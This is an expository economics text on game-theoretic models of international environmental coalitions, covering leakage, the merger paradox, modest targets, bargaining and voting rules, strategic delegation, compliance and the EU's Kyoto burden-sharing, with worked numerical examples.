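Game theorists could use the rule without a proof because they treated it as a definition. In *The Subgame Perfect Core*, Chander and Wooders (2016) trace this definition to Robert Aumann's 1961 method for deriving a characteristic function from a game. A characteristic function assigns each coalition a single number, its worth. Aumann let a coalition's members choose their strategies jointly and worked out what they could guarantee themselves whatever the outsiders did. In a pollution game, hostile outsiders could emit enormous amounts, so almost any coalition would be worth very little. Chander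 and Wooders also treat the coalition as one player, but they assume that outsiders act in their own interest.

Perry and Reny's 1994 bargaining model uses a stricter version, in which a group that signs a binding contract becomes a "composite player". It can join others in a larger coalition but can never break up.

In a revision of *Subgame Perfect Cooperation in an Extensive Game*, Chander and Wooders (2011) state the rule for games in general. If s of the n players form a coalition, the new game has n − s + 1 players. The coalition can choose any combination of its members' strategies, and its payoff is the sum of their payoffs.

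A game for two players who move in turn illustrates the rule. Player 1 can end the game at once with payoffs of (2, 1), where player 1's payoff is listed first. Otherwise, player 2 chooses between (4, 2) and (1, 3). Player 2 would choose (1, 3), so player 1 ends the game and the total payoff is 3. If the two form a coalition that is modelled as one player, that player continues and chooses (4, 2), for a total of 6. The gain comes from assuming that player 2 will accept a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3.

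A suitable payment can remove the need for that assumption. Chander and Wooders let the players make binding agreements about how to divide the total for each way the game can end. If player 1 gets 2.5 of the 6 and player 2 gets 3.5, player 2 gains by following the joint plan, and player 1 does better than by ending the game. The payment must be binding, but the players remain free to choose their moves. In a climate treaty, this would mean an enforceable payment that a country receives only if it keeps to its agreed emissions.

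Ray and Vohra make the binding agreement part of the definition of a coalition. Ismail's *The strategy of conflict and cooperation* (2018) is less strict. Players who join a coalition become its agents but may leave, and a contract is "binding" only in the sense that breaking it leaves a player worse off than keeping it. The coalition's utility need not be the sum of its members' utilities. Ismail also quotes a limitation that Ray and Vohra acknowledged in 1997. Their model at the time allowed new agreements only among members of an existing coalition, so a coalition could split but its members could not regroup with outsiders.

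Recent pollution models still treat a coalition as one maximiser facing outsiders who act alone. Grabisch and colleagues solve their model this way, and they check the second-order conditions for their own functions instead of relying on a general lemma.

### A checklist for modellers

A modeller can check the shape of the revenue functions before solving the model. If a member's marginal revenue rises with its emissions, perhaps because a plant runs more efficiently at full capacity, the split that equalises marginal revenues may be the worst one instead of the best. Suppose two members each earn e² from emitting e, and their combined emissions are 2. Sharing the emissions equally makes their marginal revenues equal but earns them only 2 in total, whereas they earn 4 if one member does all the emitting.

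*Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (2024) has a similar result for people who like risk. Every efficient division is a "jackpot", in which one person gets the whole amount in each outcome. One agent can still represent the group, but its utility function is convex, so the usual first-order conditions do not find its best choice. *Optimal allocations with distortion risk measures and mixed risk attitudes* (2025) covers groups in which some members like risk and others avoid it. Under mild conditions, it reduces such a group to two representative agents, one for each type, but the modeller still has to work out how these two divide the total risk. A coalition in which only some members have rising marginal revenue may likewise need two merged functions.

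The other conditions concern what the members know and do, so checking them usually takes evidence about the coalition itself.

| Condition | Sign that it has failed | What the modeller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's marginal revenue falls as it emits more | Giving one member all the emissions earns more than equalising marginal revenues | Compare the uneven splits directly |
| Every member emits something | The formulas give a member negative emissions | Set that member's emissions to zero and solve again for the rest |
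| Marginal damage does not fall as pollution rises | More pollution does little further harm, as in a lake that is already dead | Look for several equilibria |
| Only total pollution matters | Moving emissions from one member to another changes the damage | Let the coalition choose a list of emissions |
| The coalition maximises the plain sum of welfare | Members have different marginal revenues at the agreed emissions | Estimate the members' weights |
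| Members can pay one another | A shift in bargaining power changes the coalition's emissions | Solve again with new weights |
| The agreement binds | A member's marginal revenue is close to its own marginal damage | Treat the members as separate players, or include the penalty for breaking the agreement |
| Members share information and beliefs | Members misstate their revenues, or still disagree about the risks after seeing the same evidence | Model the members' reports and beliefs separately |

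Different failures can produce the same ratio of marginal revenues. If agents 1 and 2 both ignore their agreement, their marginal revenues are 2E and 4E. If they keep to an agreement that gives agent 1 twice the weight of agent 2, their marginal revenues are 4E and 8E. Agent 2's marginal revenue is twice agent 1's in both cases, so a modeller cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the agents are cooperating. The modeller also has to compare each agent's marginal revenue with the damage that a unit of pollution does to that agent.

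## Checking whether acting as one pays

A coalition can meet every condition for being modelled as one agent and still leave its members worse off than if they had never formed it. Agents 1 and 2 form such a coalition in the four-agent example. Economists call a coalition profitable if its members earn more in total than they would if every player acted alone. Profitability depends largely on leakage, the increase in outsiders' emissions in response to the coalition's cuts.

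### Five identical countries

Take five identical countries, each with revenue e − e²/2 and damage 0.1E². One more unit of emissions earns a country 1 − e and costs it 0.2E, so a country acting alone emits 1 − 0.2E. A member of a coalition of s countries counts the damage to all s of them and emits 1 − 0.2sE. If the remaining countries act alone, adding up all the emissions and solving for the total gives

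E = 25 / (10 + s² − s).

| Members | Total emissions | Emissions per member | Emissions per outsider | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.500 | – | 0.500 | – | −0.250 |
| 2 | 2.083 | 0.167 | 0.583 | −0.281 | −0.021 |
| 3 | 1.563 | 0.063 | 0.688 | −0.184 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 1.136 | 0.091 | 0.773 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.167 | – | 0.083 | – |

A negative payoff means only that damage exceeds revenue. If two countries join, each loses 0.222 in revenue and saves 0.191 in damage, so each is 0.031 worse off. The pair cuts its emissions by 0.667, but the three outsiders together raise theirs by 0.25, which cancels 37.5% of the cut. If each outsider had kept its emissions at 0.5, each member of the pair would have emitted 0.222 and received −0.181, a clear gain.

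A pair that maximises its total payoff can't avoid the loss by emitting as much as before. At the old emissions, one more unit brings a member a benefit of 0.5 but does the two members 1 of damage in total, so the pair will cut. Outsiders who expect this will emit more. They gain 0.688 in total, eleven times what the pair loses.

The leakage rate rises with the number of outsiders. Each outsider emits 0.2 more for every unit that total pollution falls, so with m outsiders the rate is 0.2m/(1 + 0.2m). This is 37.5% with three outsiders, 29% with two and 17% with one. A coalition of three is profitable because leakage is lower and because each member's cut benefits three countries. A pair would also be profitable with only one outsider, but it loses with two or more.

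The curvature of the damage function also matters. In the five-country example, a pair would gain if the damage coefficient were below about 0.061 instead of 0.1. With linear damage, outsiders don't react, so a pair could keep its old emissions and earn what it earned before. It will change them only if it earns more by doing so. Any pair therefore gains, and a modeller who assumes linear damage for convenience is also assuming that pairs gain from cooperating. In the identical-regions example, which has linear damage, each member of a pair gains 0.5 however many other regions there are. If damage in the five-country example were linear, with the slope it has when all countries act alone, each member of a pair would get −0.125 instead of −0.281.

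### Half of the partial coalitions lose

From Fan and Wang's results for the four-agent example, we can compare what the members of each partial coalition earn apart (when all four agents act alone) and together (when only that coalition forms). The last column gives outsiders' extra emissions as a share of the coalition's cut.

| Coalition | Apart | Together | Gain | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
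| {3,4} | 7.108 | 6.668 | −0.440 | 65% |
| {2,3,4} | 9.664 | 9.238 | −0.426 | 65% |
| {2,4} | 9.331 | 8.932 | −0.399 | 65% |
| {1,2} | 17.176 | 16.854 | −0.322 | 52% |
| {2,3} | 2.889 | 2.661 | −0.228 | 68% |
| {1,3} | 14.953 | 15.189 | 0.236 | 54% |
| {1,4} | 21.395 | 22.672 | 1.277 | 15% |
| {1,2,3} | 17.509 | 19.228 | 1.719 | 56% |
| {1,2,4} | 23.951 | 27.857 | 3.906 | 11% |
| {1,3,4} | 21.728 | 26.907 | 5.179 | 15% |

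Five of the ten coalitions lose by acting as one. They include every coalition without agent 1, because agent 1 emits most of the pollution and raises its emissions when the others cut theirs. Agent 4 also reacts strongly, so leakage is low only when both are in the coalition.

Whether a coalition gains by acting as one depends on how much its members suffer from pollution, as well as on leakage. Leakage is slightly higher for {1,3} than for {1,2}, yet {1,3} gains and {1,2} loses. Agent 3 suffers more from pollution than agent 2, so the same fall in pollution is worth more to {1,3}. That coalition gives up 4.01 in revenue and avoids 4.24 in damage, while {1,2} gives up 3.36 and avoids 3.04.

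### Who moves first

All these figures are for games in which coalitions and outsiders choose emissions at the same time. If a coalition chooses first and the outsiders can see its choice, it cannot lose by forming, because it can always pick the emissions its members would have chosen alone. The outsiders will then respond with the same emissions as in the equilibrium where everyone acts alone.

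This exposes an inconsistency in Fan and Wang's paper. Their definition of a coalition's worth lets the coalition move first, so agents 3 and 4 can secure at least the 7.108 they earn separately. But their table lists 6.668, the value for simultaneous moves, and Fan and Wang describe the first-mover and simultaneous-move values as equivalent. The entries for the other four losing coalitions are also below what the definition guarantees.

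If {3,4} moves first, it earns about 7.17 by polluting more. Agents 3 and 4 raise their combined emissions from 0.165 to 0.222, and agents 1 and 2 respond by cutting theirs from 1.215 to 1.179, so total emissions rise from 1.380 to 1.401. Agents 3 and 4 know that only about a third of any unit they add will remain once the others have adjusted, so they expect less damage from each added unit than an agent that moves at the same time as everyone else would.

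The correction is small for this pair. Fan and Wang's proposed division of the grand coalition's welfare gives agents 3 and 4 a total of 11.683, far more than 7.17, so they still have no reason to leave. But a modeller who copies the definition and solves for simultaneous moves will understate what some groups can get by leaving, and the gamma-core depends on those values.

### The merger paradox

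Industrial economists call the same problem the merger paradox. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds showed in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983) that a merger can reduce the joint profits of the merging firms. They used the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses its output taking the outputs of the others as given. The merged firm cuts its output to raise the price, but its rivals increase theirs, which can cost the merged firm more than it gained from the cut.

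The working-paper version, *Losses from Merger* (1980), splits the change in profit into the gain the merging firms would make if rivals did not respond and the loss caused by the rivals' response. For a pair in the five-country example, the corresponding gain is 0.069 per member and the loss is 0.101.

With identical firms, constant unit costs and linear demand, a merger reduces its members' combined profit unless it includes at least 80% of the industry. In suitable units, each of N firms earns 1/(N + 1)², so each firm in an industry of five earns 1/36. If four of them (80%) merge, two firms remain and each earns 1/9, which equals the four firms' combined profit before the merger. If only two merge, their combined profit falls from 2/36 to 1/25. A merger of two firms always reduces their combined profit if any other firm remains.

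Polluting countries need a smaller share, three out of five in the example above. A merged firm with constant unit costs gains nothing from having several plants, so it competes like any single firm, but a coalition of countries can spread its emissions over several members, each of which earns most from its first units of emissions. Salant and colleagues find a similar advantage for firms whose unit costs rise with output, though they note that it may be too small to offset the rivals' response.

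Some economists also question the behaviour that the model assumes, arguing that firms sophisticated enough to merge would not then ignore how their rivals respond. The same doubt applies to governments that can negotiate a binding treaty but overlook leakage when they set the target. A modeller can answer by letting the coalition anticipate how outsiders respond, or by assuming that governments foresee the loss and never form the coalition.

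### Moving first as a remedy

In the five-country example, a pair that moves first still cuts emissions, but much less, with each member emitting 0.405 instead of 0.167. Each member gets a payoff of −0.244, slightly better than the −0.25 it gets alone.

A coalition that moves first does not always cut emissions. When a member emits one more unit, the m outsiders emit less in response, so total emissions rise by only 1/(1 + 0.2m) units. Each member of a coalition of s countries therefore weighs s/(1 + 0.2m) times its own marginal damage, while a country acting alone weighs just its own marginal damage. The coalition cuts emissions if s is greater than 1 + 0.2m. A pair facing three outsiders would cut, but a pair facing eight would emit more than its members did separately.

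*Potentially Harmful International Cooperation on Global Public Good Provision* (Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke, 2012) finds nearly the same condition in a different model. Each country divides its income between private consumption and a shared good such as climate protection. Coalition members can agree to top up each other's contributions at a rate fixed in advance. The rate can also be negative, which penalises contributions. The paper suggests that fossil fuel subsidies would have this effect.

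In the main example, a coalition of k countries facing m outsiders gains from a small positive rate if k is greater than 1 + αm, where α measures how much countries value private consumption relative to the shared good. If α = 1, a coalition of three facing three outsiders would do better with a negative rate. Cooperation among a few countries can therefore reduce climate protection, even though it benefits those countries.

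To move first, a coalition must make a commitment that outsiders believe, and Finus (2004) doubts in *Modesty Pays* that this is easy. He also sees no good reason why members should have this advantage over outsiders, especially if all countries are alike. A country that leaves the coalition also loses the advantage, so the model has a built-in reward for membership. This may help explain the common finding that stable coalitions are larger when they move first, which Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024) re-examine in *The Stackelberg vs. Nash-Cournot Folk-theorem in International Environmental Agreements*.

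The direction of the outsiders' response is also an assumption. If cleaner air leads a country to spend less on protecting itself, each unit of pollution does it more harm, and it may cut its emissions too. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021), in *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, find that such responses are possible if mitigation and adaptation interact strongly enough. Leakage would then be negative, and a coalition that moved first would want to cut more than one that moved at the same time as outsiders.

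### Modest targets

A coalition can get the same result without moving first if it commits itself to a less ambitious rule. Finus lets each member count only a fraction α of the coalition's joint damage, so that its emissions satisfy

u′(e) = α × (the sum of members' marginal damages).

The coalition maximises its members' total payoff when α = 1, and if countries are identical, each member behaves as if it were alone when α = 1/s. For a pair in the five-country example, any α between 0.5 and about 0.76 makes both members better off than acting alone. The best value is 0.625, which reproduces the emissions and payoffs of a pair that moves first.

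The rule has to bind the pair to its target, which includes stopping members from cutting emissions further. At the pair's best modest target, one more unit of emissions brings a member a benefit of 0.595 but does 0.952 of damage to the two members combined, so once the outsiders have chosen their emissions, the pair would prefer to cut further. If outsiders expected it to do so, they would emit more from the start and the advantage would disappear.

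Finus considers modest targets for a different purpose, which is to attract members. His damages are linear, so outsiders do not react, and a coalition of fixed size only hurts itself by setting α below 1. But a lower target makes membership less demanding. In his model, reducing α from 1 to 3/4 never reduces the number of countries in a stable coalition, one that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, conclude that modest targets can lead to higher participation and more successful treaties, though never to the best possible outcome.

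Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives a formula for the size of this effect. His countries also have linear damages, and each member gives the other members' payoffs a weight w between 0 and 1. A country is willing to remain in a coalition of m members if

m ≤ 1 + 2/w.

A coalition can have three members at full weight, five at a weight of 1/2 and nine at a weight of 1/4. Each member's contribution is proportional to w(m − 1), which equals 2 in all three cases. Each member of the largest coalition therefore contributes as much as each member of the smallest, and benefits from more partners' contributions.

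This only works while there are more countries to attract. Once every country has joined, a lower w just reduces contributions. It also does little good if many countries would have joined on ambitious terms anyway. Harstad uses the model to explain why the Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country, while only 37 accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, but he admits that two agreements are not much evidence.

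Real treaties do seem to set modest targets. Finus cites studies finding that the Montreal, Helsinki, Oslo and Kyoto protocols cut pollution by less than would be best for their members. This counts against models that treat a coalition as one agent with α = 1. The finding doesn't show why the targets are low, since countries might be trying to limit leakage or attract members, or might have failed to agree on anything better.

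### Leaving decisions to the members

A coalition that would lose by acting as one can instead let its members choose their own emissions. Foucart and Wan (2015), in *Strategic decentralization and the provision of global public goods*, study groups, such as the European Union, that already have common institutions and can make payments between members. Each group decides whether to set emissions centrally or leave them to its members, and everyone then chooses emissions at the same time. Salant and colleagues had imagined a similar arrangement for firms, in which executives assign plants to managers but cannot influence how much the managers produce.

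In Foucart and Wan's first example, two groups of equal size each consist of countries so small that they pollute at full capacity when acting on their own. If both groups act centrally, each gets 0.84 per unit of size. If one group decentralises, its members pollute at full capacity and the other group cuts its pollution further to compensate. The decentralised group then gets 0.94 and the other gets 0.30. If both decentralise, each gets 0.17, so one group decentralises and the other continues to act as one.

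Decentralising benefits a coalition only if others make some of the cuts it gives up. A coalition that is very large relative to the others gains little, since they cannot replace its cuts. A coalition too small to make any cuts has none to give up. The members must also not mind pollution too much. When Foucart and Wan reduce the value of emitting to a third of what it was, both groups prefer to act centrally, because the rival's extra cuts no longer make up for the pollution that a group's own members add.

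Organising a second group can even increase pollution. In another example, the larger group has a capacity of 1.18 and the smaller one 0.82. If the smaller group has no common institutions, the larger group acts as a single agent and total emissions are 1.42. If the smaller group organises, the larger one decentralises and leaves the smaller one to cut emissions. Total emissions rise to 1.84, and the smaller group's payoff falls from 1.31 to 0.20 per unit of size.

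Foucart and Wan suggest that this could explain why the European Union has left most military interventions to its members, and why the United States has left much of its climate policy to its states. They acknowledge the usual explanations, that members want different things or cannot arrange suitable compensation. Because the examples fit either account, they illustrate the theory but don't test it.

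We can apply the same test to Fan and Wang's agents. Suppose agents 1 and 2 belong to one group and agents 3 and 4 to another, and each group decides whether to act as one agent. Each cell gives the total for agents 1 and 2, then the total for agents 3 and 4.

| | 3 and 4 act as one | 3 and 4 decide separately |
|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2 act as one** | 19.068, 13.665 | 16.854, 13.733 |
| **1 and 2 decide separately** | 17.745, 6.668 | 17.176, 7.108 |

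Agents 3 and 4 do better deciding separately, whatever agents 1 and 2 do. Agents 1 and 2 would gain by acting as one if agents 3 and 4 did so too, because agent 4 would then react less to their cuts. But agents 3 and 4 will decide separately, so agents 1 and 2 also do better deciding separately.

In Foucart and Wan's two-group model, at least one group always continues to act as one. The members of a decentralised group already pollute at full capacity, so they cannot respond to the other group's cuts by emitting more. Agents 3 and 4, however, can emit more when the other pair cuts, and all four agents end up acting alone. Their total welfare is then 24.284, compared with 32.733 if they had acted as two pairs.

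## How members decide and whether they comply

In Fan and Wang's four-agent example, whether agents 1 and 2 can both benefit from forming a pair depends on what agents 3 and 4 do. If agents 3 and 4 stay alone, agent 1 would need at least 2.335 to join, but agent 2 gains only 2.013, so no payment between them can make the pair worthwhile for both. If agents 3 and 4 have formed their own pair, agent 1 loses 1.301 by joining and agent 2 gains 2.624, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off.

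### Bargaining without payments

If the agents cannot pay each other, agent 2 has to compensate agent 1 by letting it emit more. Economists often predict the result of such bargaining with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the plan that maximises the product of the members' gains. With a₁ and a₂ for what the two agents would get if they failed to agree, the pair maximises

(w₁ − a₁)(w₂ − a₂).

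This leads to the same emissions as maximising a weighted sum of w₁ and w₂ in which each agent's weight is 1 divided by its gain. An agent that gains little from the deal therefore counts for more. But a₁ and a₂ depend on what agents 3 and 4 do, so the weights do too:

| | Agents 3 and 4 alone | Agents 3 and 4 paired |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of agents 1 and 2 without a deal | 14.620, 2.556 | 14.945, 2.800 |
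| Payoffs with equal weights | 12.285, 4.569 | 13.644, 5.424 |
| Payoffs with Nash bargaining | 14.621, 2.578 | 14.977, 3.173 |
| Agent 1's weight relative to agent 2's | about 25 | about 12 |

Suppose a change of plan would raise agent 1's welfare by one unit and lower agent 2's by twenty. The pair would accept the change if agents 3 and 4 were each alone, and reject it if agents 3 and 4 were paired. A single agent with fixed preferences would rank the two plans the same way in both cases. A modeller who replaces agents 1 and 2 with one player therefore has to give that player a new objective for each coalition structure.

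Fixed weights avoid this, but the same weights may not suit every coalition structure. If agent 1 always had 12 times the weight of agent 2, agent 1 would get only 14.520 when agents 3 and 4 acted alone, which is less than it would get without a deal. A ratio of 26 would make agents 1 and 2 slightly better off in either structure, but they would lose nearly all of their possible joint gain.

Payments between members solve the problem with less loss, because members then bargain only over how to divide their total payoff. *Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements* (Yu, van Ierland and colleagues, 2017) models climate treaties this way. Each member gets what it would have had with no agreement, plus a share of the coalition's gain that depends on its bargaining power. When agents 3 and 4 are paired, agents 1 and 2 together gain 1.323 by acting as one agent. If they have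 equal power, their payoffs are 15.607 and 3.461. If agent 1 has three times the power of agent 2, their payoffs are 15.937 and 3.131, but their emissions are the same.

In a model of twelve world regions, Yu and colleagues tried five measures of bargaining power: a region's patience, how much it abates, what that abatement costs it, how little it suffers from climate change, and its GDP. Sharing the gains by any of these measures had only a limited effect on free-riding. Coalitions became larger when the division also accounted for what each member could get by leaving while the others stayed together.

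Osmani and Tol (2008) compared joint welfare maximisation with several sharing rules and found it similar to Nash bargaining. But the two can differ substantially when members cannot pay each other. If agents 1 and 2 form a coalition while agents 3 and 4 act alone, total emissions are 0.944 when the coalition maximises its joint welfare and 1.313 when its members bargain.

### Voting on a common target

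Many treaties require every member to make the same percentage cut, which reduces the bargaining to a single number that members can vote on. Suppose three countries have the same costs as in the identical-regions example, where abating z costs z²/2. Country A gains 3 from each unit abated by any of the three, B gains 4 and C gains 7. If all three must abate the same amount, A prefers 9, B prefers 12 and C prefers 21. Their combined net gain is highest at 14.

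| Rule | Each abates | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3, 4 and 7 | 37.5 | 48 | 73.5 | 159 |
| Unanimity (lowest proposal) | 9 | 40.5 | 67.5 | 148.5 | 256.5 |
| Majority (median proposal) | 12 | 36 | 72 | 180 | 288 |
| Joint maximisation | 14 | 28 | 70 | 196 | 294 |

Only the lowest proposal makes all three countries better off than no agreement. The two more ambitious rules produce a larger total, but A would refuse to join unless the others paid it.

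Under majority rule, this coalition behaves like a single agent with country B's preferences. If C's gain rose from 7 to 10 per unit, joint maximisation would raise the target from 14 to 17, but the majority would still choose 12. A modeller who assumed that the coalition maximised its joint payoff would therefore overestimate both its target and its response to new evidence of damage in C.

Even this consistency disappears if the countries vote on separate national targets. Whatever the current division of cuts, two countries can outvote the third and shift some of their share onto it. The third can then offer one of them a better division, and this can continue indefinitely. No division is stable under majority voting, so no single objective can describe the coalition's choices.

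Finus reports a comparison of these voting rules in STACO, the climate model with twelve world regions. In one design, members maximise their total without restrictions. In a second, they do the same but must all cut emissions by the same percentage. In the other two, each member proposes the common percentage that is best for itself, and the coalition adopts the median proposal in one and the lowest in the other. The table gives global welfare in billions of US dollars, discounted over the years 2010 to 2110. Where a rule has several stable coalitions, the figure is their average.

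| Rule | Grand coalition, if it held | Stable coalitions, no trading | Stable coalitions, with trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint maximisation | 6,031 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| Common percentage cut | 4,589 | 2,100 | 2,982 |
| Median proposal | 4,565 | 2,103 | 3,008 |
| Lowest proposal | 3,212 | 2,407 | 3,200 |

Joint maximisation would give the highest welfare if every region took part, but it produces no stable coalition, so welfare stays at 1,960, its level without any agreement. It would require the largest cuts from regions such as China, where abatement is cheap, whereas a uniform percentage cut spreads the burden more evenly. Adopting the lowest proposal also means smaller cuts for everyone, and it makes a coalition of the European Union, China, India and the "rest of the world" region stable. Letting members trade their quotas helps further, because they can then cut emissions where it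 costs least.

The STACO results also cover votes on admitting new members. With open membership and no payments, no coalition is stable. If a majority of members must approve each newcomer, one coalition is stable (the former Soviet Union, Brazil and the rest of the world). If the vote must be unanimous, two more become stable. Voting helps because members can keep out regions that would benefit from joining but make the existing members worse off. The best of the three coalitions raises global welfare only slightly, from 1,960 to 2,190.

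In *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, Finus and Rundshagen (2009) reach the same ranking in theory. They find that a coalition is easier to sustain when forming it requires more consensus. But as Finus acknowledges, global environmental treaties almost always let any country join, so the results are better read as advice than as a description of existing treaties.

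### Choosing a representative

A country is itself a group, and its voters negotiate through representatives. *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements* (Spycher and Winkler, 2022) describes a chain that runs from voters to legislators, the head of government, ministers and finally civil servants. To influence other countries, people at each step can choose someone whose preferences differ from their own. Economists call this strategic delegation.

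Suppose two of the identical regions negotiate a treaty with payments. Each region's true gain is 1 per unit of abatement, but its representative acts as if the gain were θ. Without a treaty, each representative would abate θ. With a treaty, each region abates the sum of the two θs, and a payment splits the representatives' joint gain equally.

If both representatives share their voters' preferences, each region abates 2 and gets a payoff of 2, compared with 1.5 without a treaty. If region 1 instead sends a representative with θ = 0.4, that representative sees little benefit in a treaty and has to be paid to accept one. Each region then abates only 1.4, but region 1 receives a payment of 0.63, which raises its voters' payoff to 2.45. Region 2 gets 1.19. If both regions choose their representatives strategically, each picks one with θ = 4/7 and gets 1.63, so delegation eliminates about three-quarters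 of the gain from the treaty.

*International environmental agreements and strategic voting* models two identical countries and finds that voters elect politicians who are less green than themselves. If the pollution is fully global, these politicians ignore the environment and the treaty achieves nothing. Voters can even be better off when governments cannot negotiate, because voters then have less reason to elect such politicians.

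Strategic voters can also prefer a greener representative. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* considers two countries that differ from each other and cannot make payments to each other. Voters in one elect a government greener than the median voter, while voters in the other elect a less green one. The treaty still leads to more abatement than no cooperation would.

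Spycher and Winkler find that voters have a reason to choose a greener representative when a coalition has a modest target, with members counting only a fraction γ of their joint damage. In the identical-regions example, each member of a coalition of s regions abates γ times the sum of the representatives' θs. Every region's voters want each member to abate s, whatever γ is, so they choose θ = 1/γ. If the treaty halves the weight on damage, voters send representatives who care twice as much about damage, and the target stays the same.

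Modest targets then no longer attract extra members. But if voters elect representatives first and the representatives also decide whether to join, they all join when γ is small enough. Voters who foresee this choose greener representatives, and the grand coalition then cuts emissions by as much as the voters would want. This requires voters to know γ and be able to find candidates with the right preferences.

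Outside coalitions, voters may want a less green representative simply because other countries respond to their emissions. In the example with five identical countries and curved damage, if four governments share their voters' preferences, voters in the fifth would want a government that counted only 5/9 of their damage, because the other four would offset part of its extra emissions by cutting their own. If all five countries delegate this way, each government counts about 66% of its voters' damage, total emissions rise from 2.5 to 3.02, and each country's payoff falls from −0.25 to −0.49.

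Laboratory experiments suggest that representatives can lower contributions even without such calculations. In an experiment published in 2019, Doruk İriş, Jungmin Lee and Alessandro Tavoni divided participants into four teams, and each team elected a delegate by secret vote. The delegates played a game in which everyone lost money if total contributions fell short of a threshold, and each team shared its earnings equally. Contributions were slightly lower than when people played for themselves. They fell further when each delegate's two teammates could send suggestions, because delegates tended to follow the lower suggestion. This resembles the lowest-proposal rule, although the experiment did not impose that rule.

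In an experiment published in 2016, Manfred Milinski and colleagues let groups re-elect or replace their representatives after each round of a similar game. Groups tended to elect selfish players, who contributed little and left fairer players to make up nearly all of the shortfall. The selfish representatives and their groups earned the most. Both experiments involved small groups playing for modest sums, so they are better evidence of how delegates behave than of how much delegation affects a climate treaty.

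### Ratification

Voters or legislators may also have a say when a country has to ratify the treaty. In the three-country example, suppose A's parliament rejects any common target that leaves A with less than the 37.5 it gets without an agreement. The highest target it will accept is about 11.4, so the coalition can no longer choose 14. The total falls from 294 to 284, and further increases in C's damage do not change the target.

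Finus recounts that in 1997 the US Senate voted unanimously for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which made "meaningful" participation by developing countries a condition for ratifying a climate treaty. A government can exploit the gap between signing and ratifying. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) mentions a model in which a government with little interest in the environment improves its chances of re-election by negotiating an unpopular treaty that only its greener rival would ratify.

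### Keeping the agreement

Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, lists compliance as a condition for a stable treaty, separate from profitability and participation. Countries do break treaties. Studies counted more than 300 violations a year of the convention on trade in endangered species, and customs officers regularly intercepted shipments of ozone-depleting chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol.

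Harstad notes that compliance can be harder to secure than participation. A country decides once whether to join but can cheat at any time, and the others keep their promises until they notice. In the grand coalition of four identical regions, a region that abates 1 instead of 4 receives a payoff of 12.5 instead of 8. If the others then stop cooperating permanently, it receives 3.5 in every later period. The region therefore gains 4.5 now but loses 4.5 in each later period, so it will comply if it values next period's welfare at least half as much as this period's. This threshold is the same for any number of regions.

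Slow detection makes compliance harder to sustain. If the others take ten years to notice a violation, the region will comply only if it values welfare ten years ahead at least half as much as welfare today, a discount rate of at most about 7% a year. The threat is also open to doubt, because the other three regions would do better to keep cooperating among themselves than to carry it out.

A change of government can help or hurt. In Harstad and Kessler's model, each government wants to spend money while it is in office and would like its successors to protect the environment. A treaty lets it bind them. Let β measure how much a government cares about the future beyond ordinary discounting, with β = 1 if it has no bias towards the present. If a unit of emissions does γ of damage at home and ε in each other country, a binding treaty can have m members as long as

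m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²).

With β = 0.7 and four times as much damage at home as in each other country, a treaty can have five members instead of three. Greenhouse gases, however, do as much damage at home as in each other country (ε = γ), so the limit on membership stays below four however strong the bias. If nobody can enforce the treaty, a moderate bias can also strengthen compliance, because countries have more to lose if cooperation ends. A strong bias weakens compliance, because the punishment comes too late to matter to the government in office.

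### The European Union's climate targets

The European Union has courts, a common budget and long experience of joint decisions, so it comes closer to a single agent than most coalitions. Under the Kyoto Protocol, its 15 members at the time took on a joint target of cutting emissions by 8% from 1990 levels, on average, over 2008–2012. In June 1998, their environment ministers divided this target among themselves, and a Council decision in 2002 made the division legally binding:

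| Country | Target | Country | Target | Country | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | −28% | Belgium | −7.5% | Sweden | +4% |
| Denmark | −21% | Italy | −6.5% | Ireland | +13% |
| Germany | −21% | Netherlands | −6% | Spain | +15% |
| Austria | −13% | Finland | 0% | Greece | +25% |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | France | 0% | Portugal | +27% |

The members acted as one player towards other countries. Under Article 4 of the protocol, they all counted as compliant if their combined emissions met the joint target. Each member was responsible for its own target only if the group missed the joint one. The 15 cut their emissions by nearly 12%, although some, including Austria and Spain, emitted more than their national targets allowed and bought credits to cover the difference.

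The division looks more like a bargain than the plan of a single maximiser. Poorer members such as Portugal and Greece were allowed to increase their emissions, while Germany and the United Kingdom, whose emissions had already fallen for other reasons, took on large cuts. A single maximiser would have equalised marginal costs across members, which would have required a different division or trading between them.

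The EU now has separate systems for different sources of emissions. Power stations and heavy industry share one cap and trade allowances at a common price, which pushes their marginal abatement costs towards equality across countries. The single-agent assumption fits well here. For most other emissions, including those from road transport, buildings and farming, the Effort Sharing Regulation sets national targets for 2030 relative to 2005. These range from a 10% cut in Bulgaria to a 50% cut in Denmark, Finland, Germany, Luxembourg and Sweden, and together amount to a 40% cut. The targets depend largely on GDP per head, so the marginal cost of meeting them can differ widely between countries.

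Members can narrow these differences by trading their national allocations, which works like a payment within a coalition. Germany bought allocations from Bulgaria, Czechia and Hungary to meet its obligations for 2013–2020. A country that exceeds its limit must submit a corrective plan and loses the excess, plus 8%, from its allocation for the next year. The European Commission can also take it to court. These rules make the agreement more binding than an ordinary treaty, but they work through national governments, which still decide how to cut emissions.

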